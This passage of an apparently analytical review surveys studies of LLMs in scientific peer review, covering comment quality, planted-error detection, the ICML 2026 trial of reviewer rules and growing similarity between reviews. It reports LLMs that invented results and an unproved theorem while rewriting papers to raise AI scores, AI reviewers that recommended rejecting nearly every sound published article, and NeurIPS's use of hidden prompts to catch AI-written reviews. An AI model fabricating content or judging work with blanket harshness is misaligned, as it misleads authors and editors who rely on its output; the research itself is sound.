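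The limit of five criticisms probably raised the models' share of full marks in the last column, because a reviewer who can make only five points will tend to leave out the weakest. Kim and colleagues, however, call the limit a stricter bar for AI. Human reviews averaged nearly nine points and could include typos. The scientists gave full marks to 544 criticisms by the best humans and 259 by GPT-5.2, so an author would have got about twice as many first-rate comments from the best human, along with more that mattered less.

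The ratings of significance are also fairly noisy. When two scientists assessed the same criticism, they chose the same level of significance 60% of the time. The AI criticisms followed a set format with quotations as evidence, so the scientists could probably tell which criticisms came from AI. The format may also have raised the scores for evidence.

Kim and colleagues found 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews that the human reviews didn't share. Three of these caused most of the incorrect criticisms:

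- The models had a limited grasp of the methods that are normal in a particular subfield.
- They lost track of material spread across a long paper and its supplementary files.
- They were too critical, and treated minor issues as serious.

About a quarter of the AI criticisms appeared in no human review. Of these, 82% were correct, though they were somewhat less likely to be highly significant than the AI criticisms that humans also made. The AI reviewers also repeated each other much more than human reviewers did. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI should complement human reviewers and not replace them.

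Kim and colleagues' accuracy results look like the reverse of King and Worthington's, but the two studies count different mistakes. King and Worthington counted claims that the manuscript contradicted, and Claude made fewer of them. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study also counted criticisms that were wrong for reasons a specialist would know, such as an objection to a standard method. The human comparisons differ too, since Kim and colleagues' "best human" is the best of up to three reviewers, chosen afterwards. All three models in their study fell between the best and worst humans on correctness, so they may have been about as accurate as an average reviewer. Claude Opus 4.8 is also newer than any model that Kim and colleagues tested.

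### Harsh verdicts on published articles

Neither of these studies tested whether an AI can tell a publishable paper from an unpublishable one. Hamroun asked four current LLMs, two proprietary and two open-weight, for verdicts on 200 articles published in 2026. The articles came from 20 general-science, life-science and medical journals, including Nature, Science and Cell. Each model reviewed every article under a blinded protocol, and 605 of the 800 reviews (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection.

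The four models varied widely around this average. One gave these harsh verdicts to 17.5% of the articles and another to all 200. The total implies that the other two each gave them to at least 85%. If a model judges every article harshly, its verdicts give an editor no information, however good its reasons.

Hamroun then planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each manuscript, chosen to suit its field. The worst model detected 17.0% of the flaws and the best detected 60.5%.

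### Are published articles a fair test?

Hamroun treats harsh verdicts on published articles as a sign of low specificity, or too many false alarms. This assumes that an article in a leading journal doesn't need major revision. Such articles have been through review and usually improved, so a model that recommends rejecting most of them is probably too strict. But accepted papers can still have flaws. Editors accept papers with known limitations, and one NeurIPS committee rejected half of the papers that another accepted.

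Combining major revision with rejection also makes the models look harsher. At many journals, an invitation to make major revisions is good news, and at Organization Science only a minority of reviewed papers get one. A filter that passed papers rated "major revision" would behave very differently from one that rejected them.

The most useful comparison would be with human reviewers who didn't know the articles had been published. They might be harsh too. Peters and Ceci resubmitted published psychology articles to the same journals as new work, and the journals rejected most of those they didn't recognize.

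The spread between models is harder to explain away. They read the same articles, so 17.5% and 100% can't both be close to the right share of harsh verdicts. Other models err toward leniency. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* found that its two open-weight models inflated scores, missed errors and described figures they had not been given. Guo's tests at ICLR found similar swings between versions of a single model.

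A sample of accepted articles also can't show whether a model is harsher on weaker papers. That requires rejected papers too, which the AIPR test on ICLR submissions included.

The planted flaws avoid most of these problems, since Hamroun knew that each flaw was there. Their severity still matters, because a model's review might reasonably focus on a worse problem that was already in the article.

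### Comments, verdicts and errors

The findings of the three studies can all be right, because the studies test different abilities. Useful comments are accurate, important and specific enough for an author to act on. Calibrated verdicts recommend rejection about as often as they should, and for the right papers. Reliable error detection means finding serious flaws without reporting ones that don't exist.

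Suppose a paper has one fatal statistical mistake and several smaller faults. A review that clearly explains four of the smaller faults would be useful to the paper's author. It could easily beat a vaguer human review in a comparison like King and Worthington's, and a specialist could give all four points full marks. But it would have missed the reason to reject the paper, and if the reviewer recommended rejection anyway, as it did for every other paper, the verdict would be right only by accident.

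Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the reviews that beat the rapidPeer experts, but it was clearly more lenient than the human reviewers in Guo's test on ICLR papers, and it caught only 52 of 100 planted errors in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026). The papers and prompts were different each time, so the three results aren't strictly comparable, but they show that a model can do well at the first task without doing well at the others.

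Litvak put ten errors into each of ten psychology papers by changing some passages and deleting others. The models found nearly all of the first set of errors, so Litvak replaced that set with subtler errors. The table shows some of the results. Refine.ink and Reviewer3 are commercial reviewing services.

| System | Errors caught, of 100 | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
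| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.30 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | subscription |

GPT-5.5 caught the most errors but also made more than twice as many comments as Claude. As in AAAI's planted-error test, nobody counted how many comments were justified, so GPT-5.5 may have led partly because it commented more. Litvak only spot-checked the 100 planted errors, and warns against drawing strong conclusions from small differences in the results.

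Together the systems caught 93 errors, more than any one caught alone, because each missed different ones. Repeating a review with the same model found nothing new. Refine.ink added the most to the best single model. The American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have agreed to add its assessments to their journals' submission process. An editor who pools several systems' findings, however, also has to read all their false alarms.

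The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration and about reporting all measures and exclusions. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked, so a careful reviewer would ask about the missing statements.

Human reviewers miss errors too, but Litvak didn't test any, so the results don't show whether an expert would do better or worse than 71 out of 100. Heng Li, who is otherwise critical of AI reviews, agrees that spotting errors is one of AI's strengths. Clanuwat argues that researchers have focused too much on whether AI reviews imitate human ones, and should test error detection in its own right.

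### Why triage needs more than good comments

Triage depends on accurate verdicts and error detection, because a missed flaw wastes reviewers' time and a false alarm can get a good paper rejected. A mistaken comment to an author matters less, because the author can usually recognize and ignore it.

Suppose 100 of a journal's 1,000 submissions have a fatal flaw, and the journal rejects every paper in which a model reports one. The model also reports a fatal flaw in 10% of the sound papers, a rate chosen only for illustration. The table uses the highest and lowest detection rates from Hamroun's test.

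| | Detects 60.5% | Detects 17.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed papers rejected | about 60 | 17 |
| Flawed papers missed | about 40 | 83 |
| Sound papers rejected | 90 | 90 |
| Sound papers, as a share of all rejections | 60% | 84% |

Even with the better model, most of the rejected papers would be sound, because sound papers are so much more common. If the model raised false alarms for only 1% of sound papers, the share of rejected papers that were sound would fall to about 13%. The false-alarm rate therefore matters at least as much as the detection rate measured in the planted-error tests. An editor who checked each reported flaw before rejecting a paper could avoid many of these mistakes, but would lose some of the time saved.

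Good comments are easier to use before a paper reaches the editor. King and Worthington discuss one option, in which journals would publish an official review prompt. Authors would run it themselves, then submit the AI review with a letter explaining where they disagree. Turner suggests that authors try something similar before any journal requires it.

The burden on authors depends on how many comments they have to answer. Li is much less worried about optional AI feedback than about AI comments in ordinary journal review, where authors must respond to every point. Li describes an AI that made more than 30 comments on one paper. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 averaged 51 comments per paper with high reasoning and 70 without it.

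## ICML 2026: a randomized trial of rules for reviewers

The reviews in those three studies came from either a person or an AI. In practice, many reviewers write their own reviews with some help from an LLM, and conferences have to decide how much help to allow. The machine-learning conference ICML tested two rules on submissions to its 2026 meeting. Dudík and colleagues found that the choice of rule made almost no difference to scores or decisions. This result helps organizers choose a rule, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of LLMs themselves, because many reviewers used them under both rules.

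### Two rules and who chose them

ICML had banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025. For 2026, ICML offered two rules:

- The ban: reviewers could not use an LLM at any stage, apart from incidental use in tools such as web search and spelling checkers.
- The permissive rule: reviewers could use an LLM to understand the paper, explore related work and polish their own text. They could not ask it to summarize the paper, list strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors, or outline or write the review. They could upload the paper only to services that don't train on it and that limit how long they keep it.

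Authors could accept either rule or insist on the ban, which they did for 29% of the 23,918 papers in the main track. Those who insisted on it had to be willing to review under it too. Of the 16,824 reviewers asked, 16% preferred the ban, 34% preferred the permissive rule and 50% would accept either. Each reviewer followed one rule for all their papers. The organizers report that nobody who strongly preferred the permissive rule had to work under the ban (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, 2026).

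### Randomizing papers and reviewers

The trial worked within these preferences and made two comparisons:

- Papers: ICML took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either rule and randomly moved 1,686 of them to the ban. Only reviewers under the ban could review these. The other 15,191 stayed under the permissive rule.
- Reviewers: ICML took reviewers who accepted either rule and whose papers all allowed both. It randomly assigned 1,008 of them to the ban and 912 to the permissive rule. The analysis covers 940 papers with reviews from both groups, so differences between papers can't explain the results.

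The table shows the results of the paper comparison.

| | Ban | Permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1–6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average confidence of reviewers (1–5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Only the difference in length is clear. Reviews under the permissive rule were about 7% longer in this comparison and 5.5% longer in the reviewer comparison, which also showed no difference in scores or confidence.

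Area chairs rated the reviews of papers under the permissive rule slightly higher, by 0.08 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for review length halved this gap, and the reviewer comparison showed no gap. In an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, Goldberg and colleagues found that padding reviews with useless text was enough to raise evaluators' ratings of them.

The acceptance rates are close enough to exclude a large effect of the rule on the rate. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with anything from a 2.7-point fall under the permissive rule to a 1.7-point rise. But similar acceptance rates don't show that the decisions were equally good, because the rate would have been the same if the permissive rule had led the conference to accept 100 weak papers in place of 100 strong ones.

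The comparison between papers also mixes the two rules, because papers under the permissive rule could have reviewers under either one. Judging by the published counts, about 40% of those papers' reviews came from people under the ban. Dudík and colleagues found similar results whatever the mix of reviewers on a paper.

### What reviewers said they did

To measure noncompliance with the assigned rules, the researchers ran an anonymous survey after the review process ended, and 1,486 committee members responded. Of the reviewers under the ban, 22.5% said they had used an LLM. Of those under the permissive rule, 91.5% said they had used one, and 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use. The most common forbidden uses were asking for feedback, questions or edge cases to raise (24%), having the LLM draft an outline or part of the review (16%), and asking it to identify strengths or weaknesses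 (15%).

Many reviewers also used LLMs in ways the permissive rule didn't mention. For example, 41% had an LLM check the paper's technical correctness, which is hard to separate from judging the paper. Reviewers who admitted to inappropriate or borderline use often blamed their workload, a lack of time or uncertainty about what was acceptable.

The survey may understate noncompliance. Only about 7% of reviewers answered, the best-rated reviewers were overrepresented, and ICML excluded people it had already caught. Pangram, the detector that Organization Science used, gave a much higher estimate. In a sample of 500 reviews from each group in the reviewer comparison, it classified 52% of reviews written under the ban as at least partly AI-generated, compared with 65% under the permissive rule. Detectors can mistake polished human writing for AI writing, so the true figure under the ban is uncertain.

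ICML gave area chairs no specific rules on LLMs. Of the 160 who answered the survey, 75 had used one, often to combine the reviewers' views. An LLM may therefore have influenced decisions even on papers whose reviewers all obeyed the ban.

### How noncompliance dilutes the comparison

The trial compares reviewers who were given different rules, which is what an organizer needs to know. It doesn't compare people who used an LLM with people who didn't. When some reviewers under the ban use LLMs and some under the permissive rule don't, the two groups become more alike, and any effect of LLM use becomes harder to see:

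difference between groups = effect of LLM use × difference in the share of reviewers who use LLMs

Suppose using an LLM raises a reviewer's score by 0.2 points. The table shows how large a difference the trial would find, depending on how many reviewers in each group used one.

| | Perfect separation | Survey's figures | Detector's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use under the ban | 0% | 22.5% | 52% |
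| Use under the permissive rule | 100% | 91.5% | 65% |
| Difference in use | 100 points | 69 points | 13 points |
| Difference in average score | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

The reviewer comparison was compatible with a score difference of up to about 0.07 points in either direction. If the survey's estimate of how many people used LLMs is accurate, using one changed scores by at most about 0.1 points. If the detector's estimate is accurate instead, the effect could be as large as half a point, which could easily decide whether a borderline paper is accepted.

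This simplified calculation assumes that the rule affects reviews only by changing whether people use an LLM, and it treats using one to fix a sentence the same as asking it for a verdict. The detector also can't identify reviewers who used an LLM only to understand a paper. Even so, the near-zero result doesn't prove that LLMs have no effect on reviewing. It also doesn't show what would happen if a conference let reviewers delegate their judgment, since both rules forbade that.

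About 76% of reviewers who used an LLM said it improved their reviews, and the same share said it saved time. The trial doesn't show whether they were right, because the area chairs' quality ratings have the same dilution problem and nobody measured the time spent reviewing.

### 497 papers rejected for their reviewers' breaches

In March 2026, during the review process, ICML announced that it had detected LLM use in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers subject to the ban. Every case was checked by hand, and Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000. ICML deleted the reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had broken the ban in more than half of their reviews.

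Each submission to ICML must name a qualified author to serve as a "reciprocal reviewer", and 398 of the people caught had this role. ICML also desk-rejected the 497 papers that had named them, about 2% of all submissions. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows it to reject all of a negligent reviewer's papers "regardless of the merit of the submission". If the 497 papers were as good as the average submission, ICML would otherwise have accepted about 130 of them.

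The machine-learning researcher Ben Recht calls the episode a farce in Theory of Computing Report's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (2026). He objects that ICML based its rules on a survey that only 74 of 500 people answered, assigned some reviewers to a rule arbitrarily, and then rejected papers for breaches of it. A reviewer willing to accept either rule could have a paper rejected for something the other rule allowed.

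The organizers answer that everyone under the ban had agreed to it, and that they had warned in the published policy that reviewers who broke it could lose their own submissions. This is a good defense of punishing the reviewers, but a weaker one of punishing their co-authors, who had no way to supervise a confidential review. Some reviewers also had less choice than the organizers suggest, because anyone whose co-authors insisted on the ban for a joint paper had to be willing to follow it.

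Enforcement was also uneven. ICML caught fewer than 5% of the reviewers under the ban, although 22.5% of those surveyed admitted to using an LLM. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they may have caught only the most careless. Some respondents argued that such rules "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors", and proposed judging reviewers by the quality of their reviews instead. Others thought a complete ban was the only defensible rule, because any permitted use would gradually expand.

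NeurIPS made similar checks later in 2026, which also divided researchers, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Sören Auer, a computer scientist who was reviewing for NeurIPS, said the checks treated reviewers as suspects. He had initially rejected a paper because he mistook one of the checks for cheating by its authors. Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, reported "overwhelming support" from researchers who were tired of reviews pasted from a chatbot.

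### The AI Review Lottery

Earlier evidence had suggested that LLM use makes reviews more generous. In *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran the detector GPTZero on all 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024 and estimated that at least 15.8% were AI-assisted. The AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.14 points higher, on a ten-point scale, than human reviews of the same papers. When the two gave a paper different scores, the AI-assisted review's score was higher 53.4% of the time.

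Researchers took about 2,600 papers with exactly one AI-assisted review and matched each with a paper on a similar topic that had only human reviews and the same scores from all but one reviewer. Papers with an AI-assisted review were accepted 3.1 percentage points more often, and the gap was 4.9 points for borderline papers.

In this observational study, reviewers chose for themselves whether to use an LLM. Those who did may have been busier or less expert, and might have given higher scores even without one. Comparing reviews of the same paper removes differences between papers but not between reviewers, whereas random assignment at ICML removed both.

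The ICML trial doesn't refute the earlier result, though. A gap of 0.14 points on ICLR's scale equals roughly 0.08 on ICML's. Even with the survey's figures for LLM use, a gap that size would make the two groups differ by only about 0.05 points, too little for the reviewer comparison to detect reliably.

### Feedback for reviewers at ICLR 2025

For its 2025 conference, ICLR tried a different use of LLMs, giving reviewers private feedback on reviews they had already written. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system pointed out vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore the advice, and area chairs never saw it.

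The researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups and selected none of the reviews in the first group for feedback, half in the second and all in the third. Reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the reviews in the control group.

Being selected for feedback made reviews only 14 words longer on average, because most reviewers changed nothing and some of those selected received no feedback. Reviews that were updated after feedback grew by 80 words, but this figure is a less reliable measure of the feedback's effect because those reviewers chose to make changes. They tended to have submitted early, and they may have been more conscientious to begin with.

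Two AI researchers compared 100 updated reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the updated version 89% of the time. The sample included only reviews that had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result shows what feedback can do when reviewers act on most of it. Authors' replies were 6% longer when their reviewer had been selected for feedback.

ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a rise of up to about three percentage points.

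### The NeurIPS 2026 experiment

The NeurIPS experiment should provide better data on what reviewers do with an LLM. It compares unaided reviewing with two kinds of LLM assistance and assigns the conditions separately for each paper, so the same person can review one paper alone and another with help. Researchers can then compare a reviewer's aided and unaided reviews. Both reviewers and authors must consent.

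The LLM is built into the conference's reviewing website, which records every question reviewers ask it and every answer they get. Researchers will therefore be able to tell a reviewer who asked what a term meant from one who asked for a list of weaknesses, without relying on reviewers' memories or an AI detector. Someone assigned to work unaided could still open another chatbot, and the records wouldn't show it. NeurIPS does not appear to have published any results yet.

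## ICLR 2026 and 2027: reviews and papers become more alike

The ICML trial measured how a rule on LLMs changed scores and decisions, but not whether reviewers of the same paper still noticed different things, which is a large part of the reason for having several reviewers. Two studies of ICLR reviews looked at this. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues) found that AI reviews resembled each other slightly more than other reviews did. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) found that reviewers of the same paper repeated each other's criticisms far more often at ICLR 2027 than a year earlier. There is much less evidence that papers are becoming more alike, and it comes mainly from an experiment on 60 papers.

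### How similar the texts are

Baumann and colleagues used all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026. The detector Pangram had classified 15,899 of these reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated. Software from OpenAI turned each review into an embedding, a long list of numbers that comes out similar for texts that discuss similar things in similar language. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if the lists point in exactly the same direction, and lower the more the texts differ. The researchers averaged it in two ways:

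- Similarity within a paper compares the reviews that different reviewers wrote about the same paper. If three reviews have pairwise similarities of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84, the paper's figure is 0.82.
- Similarity between papers compares reviews of different papers. A high figure means that reviews sound much the same whatever the paper is about.

For the real ICLR reviews, the researchers report that similarity between reviews of different papers averaged 0.486 for fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest, which include human reviews written with some AI help. The difference is statistically significant, but with over 100 million pairs of AI reviews, almost any difference would be. A random pair of AI reviews would be more alike than a random pair of other reviews about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

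Part of this small gap comes from length, because AI reviews averaged 507 words and the others 424. Among reviews of similar length, the averages were 0.480 and 0.471, and the 58% fell to about 54%. The gap grew slightly when the researchers kept only the sections on weaknesses and questions, so standard phrases in the summaries don't explain it.

The differences were much larger in a simulation, in which GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each reviewed the same 60 ICLR papers.

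| | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity within a paper | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Similarity between papers, GPT-5.1 | 0.470 | 0.646 |
| Similarity between papers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.470 | 0.553 |

Both models followed the same prompt, which asked for a fixed format. This probably explains much of the contrast with the real reviews. Claude's most common phrase, "how does the method handle", appeared in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers. The most common phrase in the AI reviews that ICLR received appeared in 0.8% of them. Reviewers who use AI on their own choose different models and prompts, which preserves some variety. A conference that runs one system on every paper, as AAAI did, would get reviews more like the simulated ones.

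How much AI reviews vary also depends on the system's design. *ScholarPeer* (2026) scored the diversity of reviews at 0.43 for human committees, 0.31 for its own system of several AI agents working together, and only 0.01 to 0.02 for models fine-tuned to write reviews.

### Whose scores matched the decisions

Human scores predicted ICLR's decisions better than AI scores did, which Baumann and colleagues present as a practical cost of AI reviewers thinking alike.

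The comparison was uneven, though. It used 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind. Judging by the published totals, these papers had roughly 2.5 human reviews each but only about 1.4 AI reviews. An average of more reviews contains less noise and should predict decisions better, even if single reviews of both kinds are equally good. The researchers repeated the test on 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind. The table gives the AUROC in both tests:

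| | Human scores | AI scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one review of each kind | 0.822 | 0.710 | 0.112 |
| At least two reviews of each kind | 0.798 | 0.751 | 0.047 |

More than half of the gap disappeared. The AI average also predicted better when it included at least two reviews, which would be surprising if the extra AI reviews just repeated the first. The comparison isn't exact because the two sets of papers differ in other ways, but uneven averaging probably explains much of the original gap.

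Something other than the models may explain the rest of the gap. If area chairs ignored reviews that looked AI-generated, the scores in those reviews would predict decisions poorly even if the scores were sound. Reviewers who have an LLM write the whole review may also be those who would have written careless reviews themselves.

In the simulation, the two models' scores correlated unusually well with each other (0.49), while AI scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with human ones. Human reviewers' scores also correlated weakly with each other. On the same 60 papers, the correlation was 0.14 between two human reviewers and 0.26 between GPT-5.1 and a human reviewer, so GPT-5.1 agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with each other.

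### Higher scores for rewritten papers

In another test, LLMs rewrote the 60 papers without any new research, and AI reviewers scored both versions. Across 24 combinations of models and instructions, the rewritten papers scored an average of 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale. Every AI reviewer gave more papers a higher score after rewriting than a lower one. If a venue used such scores as a filter, authors near the cut-off could benefit from rewriting alone.

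Baumann and colleagues describe the changes as mostly stylistic, but when they inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point, they found that the software had sometimes made things up. One paper had gained a section of invented results, and another a theorem with no proof. Style therefore can't account for all of the 0.45-point gain. Some of it may reflect fabrication, LLMs' preference for LLM-written text, or real improvements in clarity. The researchers didn't have human experts compare the two versions blind, which would have helped separate these explanations.

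Rewriting also made the papers more alike. The average similarity between their abstracts and introductions rose 6.5%, from 0.497 to 0.529. (The published analysis covers 6,903 pairs, but 60 papers make only 1,770, so it isn't clear exactly which versions were included.) Two closely related OpenAI models did all the rewriting, with the same goal. Papers would probably converge less if their authors used a variety of tools and edited the results.

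### Counting repeated criticisms

Embeddings can't show whether two reviews make the same point. Two reviewers may use similar language to describe different flaws, or describe one flaw in very different words. Gusev therefore counted the criticisms themselves. An LLM, GPT-6 Luna, listed every problem that each review raised, and then grouped problems that the authors could answer with a single fix. Gusev's measure is critique overlap:

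critique overlap = problems that both reviews raise / problems in the review that raises fewer

Suppose a paper has three reviews:

| Review | Problems raised |
|---|---|
| A | No comparison with a rival method, too few datasets, a gap in a proof, an unreadable figure |
| B | No comparison with the same rival method, no error bars, high computing costs, undefined symbols, a missing citation |
| C | No error bars, an overstated conclusion, no code, an untested assumption, no discussion of failures |

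A and B share one problem, and A raises only four, so their overlap is 25%. B and C share one of five, or 20%, and A and C share none. The paper's critique overlap is the average of the three, 15%. Review C adds four problems that A and B didn't raise. If C had complained about a comparison with a different rival method, that would also have counted as a new problem.

Gusev applied this to 19,461 papers from ICLR 2026 and 40,559 from ICLR 2027, using reviews from the discussion phase in both years.

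| | ICLR 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Critique overlap | 12.0% | 21.3% |
| Problems per review | 7.20 | 7.31 |
| Different problems in three reviews | 19.92 | 18.98 |
| New problems in a third review | 6.12 | 5.46 |

Overlap among reviews stayed at about 9% to 11% from 2020 to 2025, then rose by more than three quarters in a year. The earlier figures come from final versions of the reviews, so they aren't strictly comparable. Authors lost less feedback than this rise suggests. A third review still added 5.46 new problems on average, only 11% fewer than the year before, and about three quarters of its content was new.

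Some repetition is also useful, because an area chair has more reason to believe a proof has a gap if two reviewers notice it independently. Repetition is a problem when the reviewers didn't reach the point independently, because an area chair can then mistake it for confirmation.

The measurement depends on LLMs, but it seems fairly robust. Luna found 97% of the criticisms that people had marked in a separate set of reviews. Nobody has checked Luna's grouping against human judgments, but when three other models did the whole analysis on a sample of papers, each found a rise of 8 to 10 points. But reviews of the same paper were hardly more similar in 2027 than in 2026 on Gusev's own version of the embedding measure, so a conference that monitored only the similarity of whole reviews would have missed the change.

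In 2027, ICLR's review form was changed to ask for "critical" weaknesses instead of just weaknesses, which may have contributed to the rise in overlap. People who have to name the most serious flaws are more likely to choose the same ones than people who list whatever they notice. Reviewers didn't shorten their lists, which counts against this explanation, but Gusev didn't test the effect of the new wording directly. Overlap rose less at NeurIPS, from 8.0% to 9.1% between 2024 and 2025, and at ICML, from 8.4% to 11.6% between 2025 and 2026.

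### What AI-flagged reviews explain

Gusev used a detector called MELD to flag reviews that an LLM had probably written or edited. It flagged 45% of ICLR's reviews in 2026 and 63% in 2027. The table groups pairs of reviews of the same paper by whether MELD flagged neither, one or both.

| Flagged reviews in the pair | None | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs, 2026 | 32% | 47% | 21% |
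| Share of pairs, 2027 | 15% | 45% | 40% |
| Critique overlap, 2026 | 10.8% | 11.9% | 14.1% |
| Critique overlap, 2027 | 14.5% | 17.9% | 27.5% |

The growing number of flagged reviews explains very little of the rise in overlap. If each kind of pair had kept its 2026 overlap and only the mix of pairs had changed, total overlap would have risen from 12.0% to about 12.6%. Nearly all of the rise came from greater overlap within each kind of pair, especially between two flagged reviews, where it almost doubled. Reviewers may have moved from using LLMs to polish their own text to using them to find problems, or newer models may more often identify the same problems in a paper. The detector can't distinguish these possibilities.

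Overlap between reviews that the detector hadn't flagged also rose, by 3.7 points. If overlap had risen by that much for every pair, the total increase would have been 3.7 points instead of 9.3. Gusev attributes the 5.6-point difference to pairs with flagged reviews, but calls this an accounting exercise and not an estimate of what LLMs caused.

The increase in similarity among unflagged reviews is harder to explain. Some may be human reviews polished by an LLM, since MELD misses about 60% of these, but polishing raised overlap by just half a point in Gusev's tests. Gusev speculates that reviewers may also ask an LLM for criticisms and write them up in their own words, which no text detector would catch. The new review form may also have made reviews more alike, since it applied to everyone.

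Better evidence about LLMs comes from comparing reviews of the same paper, because some papers have more obvious flaws than others. In 2026 and 2027, two flagged reviews of a paper overlapped 4.5 points more than two unflagged reviews of that paper. Two further tests make it unlikely that the detector or the writing style produced this gap:

- Gusev flagged the highest-scoring 45% of reviews from before ChatGPT, when few if any reviewers could have used an LLM in this way. Those reviews overlapped no more than the rest, or even less.
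- LLMs rewrote old human reviews from an outline of their points. This raised overlap by only 0.9 points.

Reviewers still chose whether to use an LLM, so those who did may differ in other ways. The detector's accuracy is also uncertain. A second detector, GigaCheck, flagged only 17% of the 2027 reviews, but pairs of reviews it flagged showed a similar gap.

### Why shared errors matter

Several reviewers are more reliable than one only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each recommend the wrong decision on 20% of papers, and the majority decides. If they judge independently, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or when all three do:

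3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or 10.4%

If all three always give the same answer, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and the second and third reviews add nothing. The difference grows with more reviewers. A majority of five would be wrong 5.8% of the time if they judged independently, but still 20% if they always agreed. Real reviewers fall in between. If the three gave one shared answer on half of the papers and judged the rest independently, the majority would be wrong 15.2% of the time.

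A model could make up for this by being more accurate. In this example, a single model that erred on fewer than 10.4% of papers would beat the three independent people together.

In the study of Nature-family papers, Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism about six times as often as two human reviewers did (20.9% against 3.4%). AI reviewers overlapped much less with people than with each other, so replacing one person on a panel with one AI hardly reduced the variety of criticisms, but replacing everyone with AI would reduce it.

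### One model at every venue

The same problem can arise between venues. In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models, so their errors coincide. A good paper that one venue wrongly rejects is then much less likely to be accepted at another.

Suppose each venue has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good paper. If four venues decide independently, the chance that all of them reject it is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If one model decides for all four and always gives the same answer, the chance stays at 30%.

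Independence helps weak papers as well. The table also includes a weak paper that each venue wrongly accepts with a probability of 0.3.

| Venues tried | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good paper rejected everywhere, independent venues | 30% | 9% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Good paper rejected everywhere, one shared model | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Weak paper accepted somewhere, independent venues | 30% | 51% | 66% | 76% |
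| Weak paper accepted somewhere, one shared model | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A shared model would therefore stop authors from resubmitting weak papers until one is accepted, but it would also keep some good papers from being published. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which mistake does more harm. Readers can ignore a weak paper, though it wastes their time, but they can't use a good one that is never published.

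Nobody has measured such shutouts in publishing, but *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) measured them among job applicants. It covered about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all screened candidates with software from one company, pymetrics. Among people who applied for four jobs, the software recommended rejecting 10% from all four. It recommended rejecting 42% of applications on average, so the figure would have been about 3% (0.42⁴) if the decisions had been independent. Among people who applied for ten jobs, it recommended rejecting 4% every time, which would be extremely rare with independent decisions.

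Some of this excess comes from weaker candidates, who would do badly anywhere, rather than from the shared software. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent fictional applications to 108 large companies. About as many applicants failed everywhere as would be expected if the companies had decided independently. But the experiment's designers had tried to make the applications equally appealing, which removes most of the differences in quality that would make employers agree, so the comparison exaggerates how independent ordinary employers are. Authors can also revise a paper between submissions, while pymetrics reused an applicant's test results for up to 330 days.

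Current AI reviewers also vary in their judgments. Hamroun's four models disagreed widely about the same articles, and successive versions of Claude Opus disagreed about many papers. Two venues using different models or cut-offs would often reach different decisions.

### A defence of monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the danger is smaller than it looks. If the number of places is fixed, a shared algorithm changes which candidates miss out but not how many. The first employer hires its favourite and the next hires the best of those who remain, so a runner-up gets a job even though every employer ranks the candidates in the same way.

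This reply works for venues that fill a set number of places from a ranking, but less well for a filter with a fixed cut-off, which the four-venue example assumes. Such a filter excludes a paper that scores too low even if a venue has room for it. Guo suggested ranking papers instead of using a fixed score because models change, and this problem is another reason to rank them.

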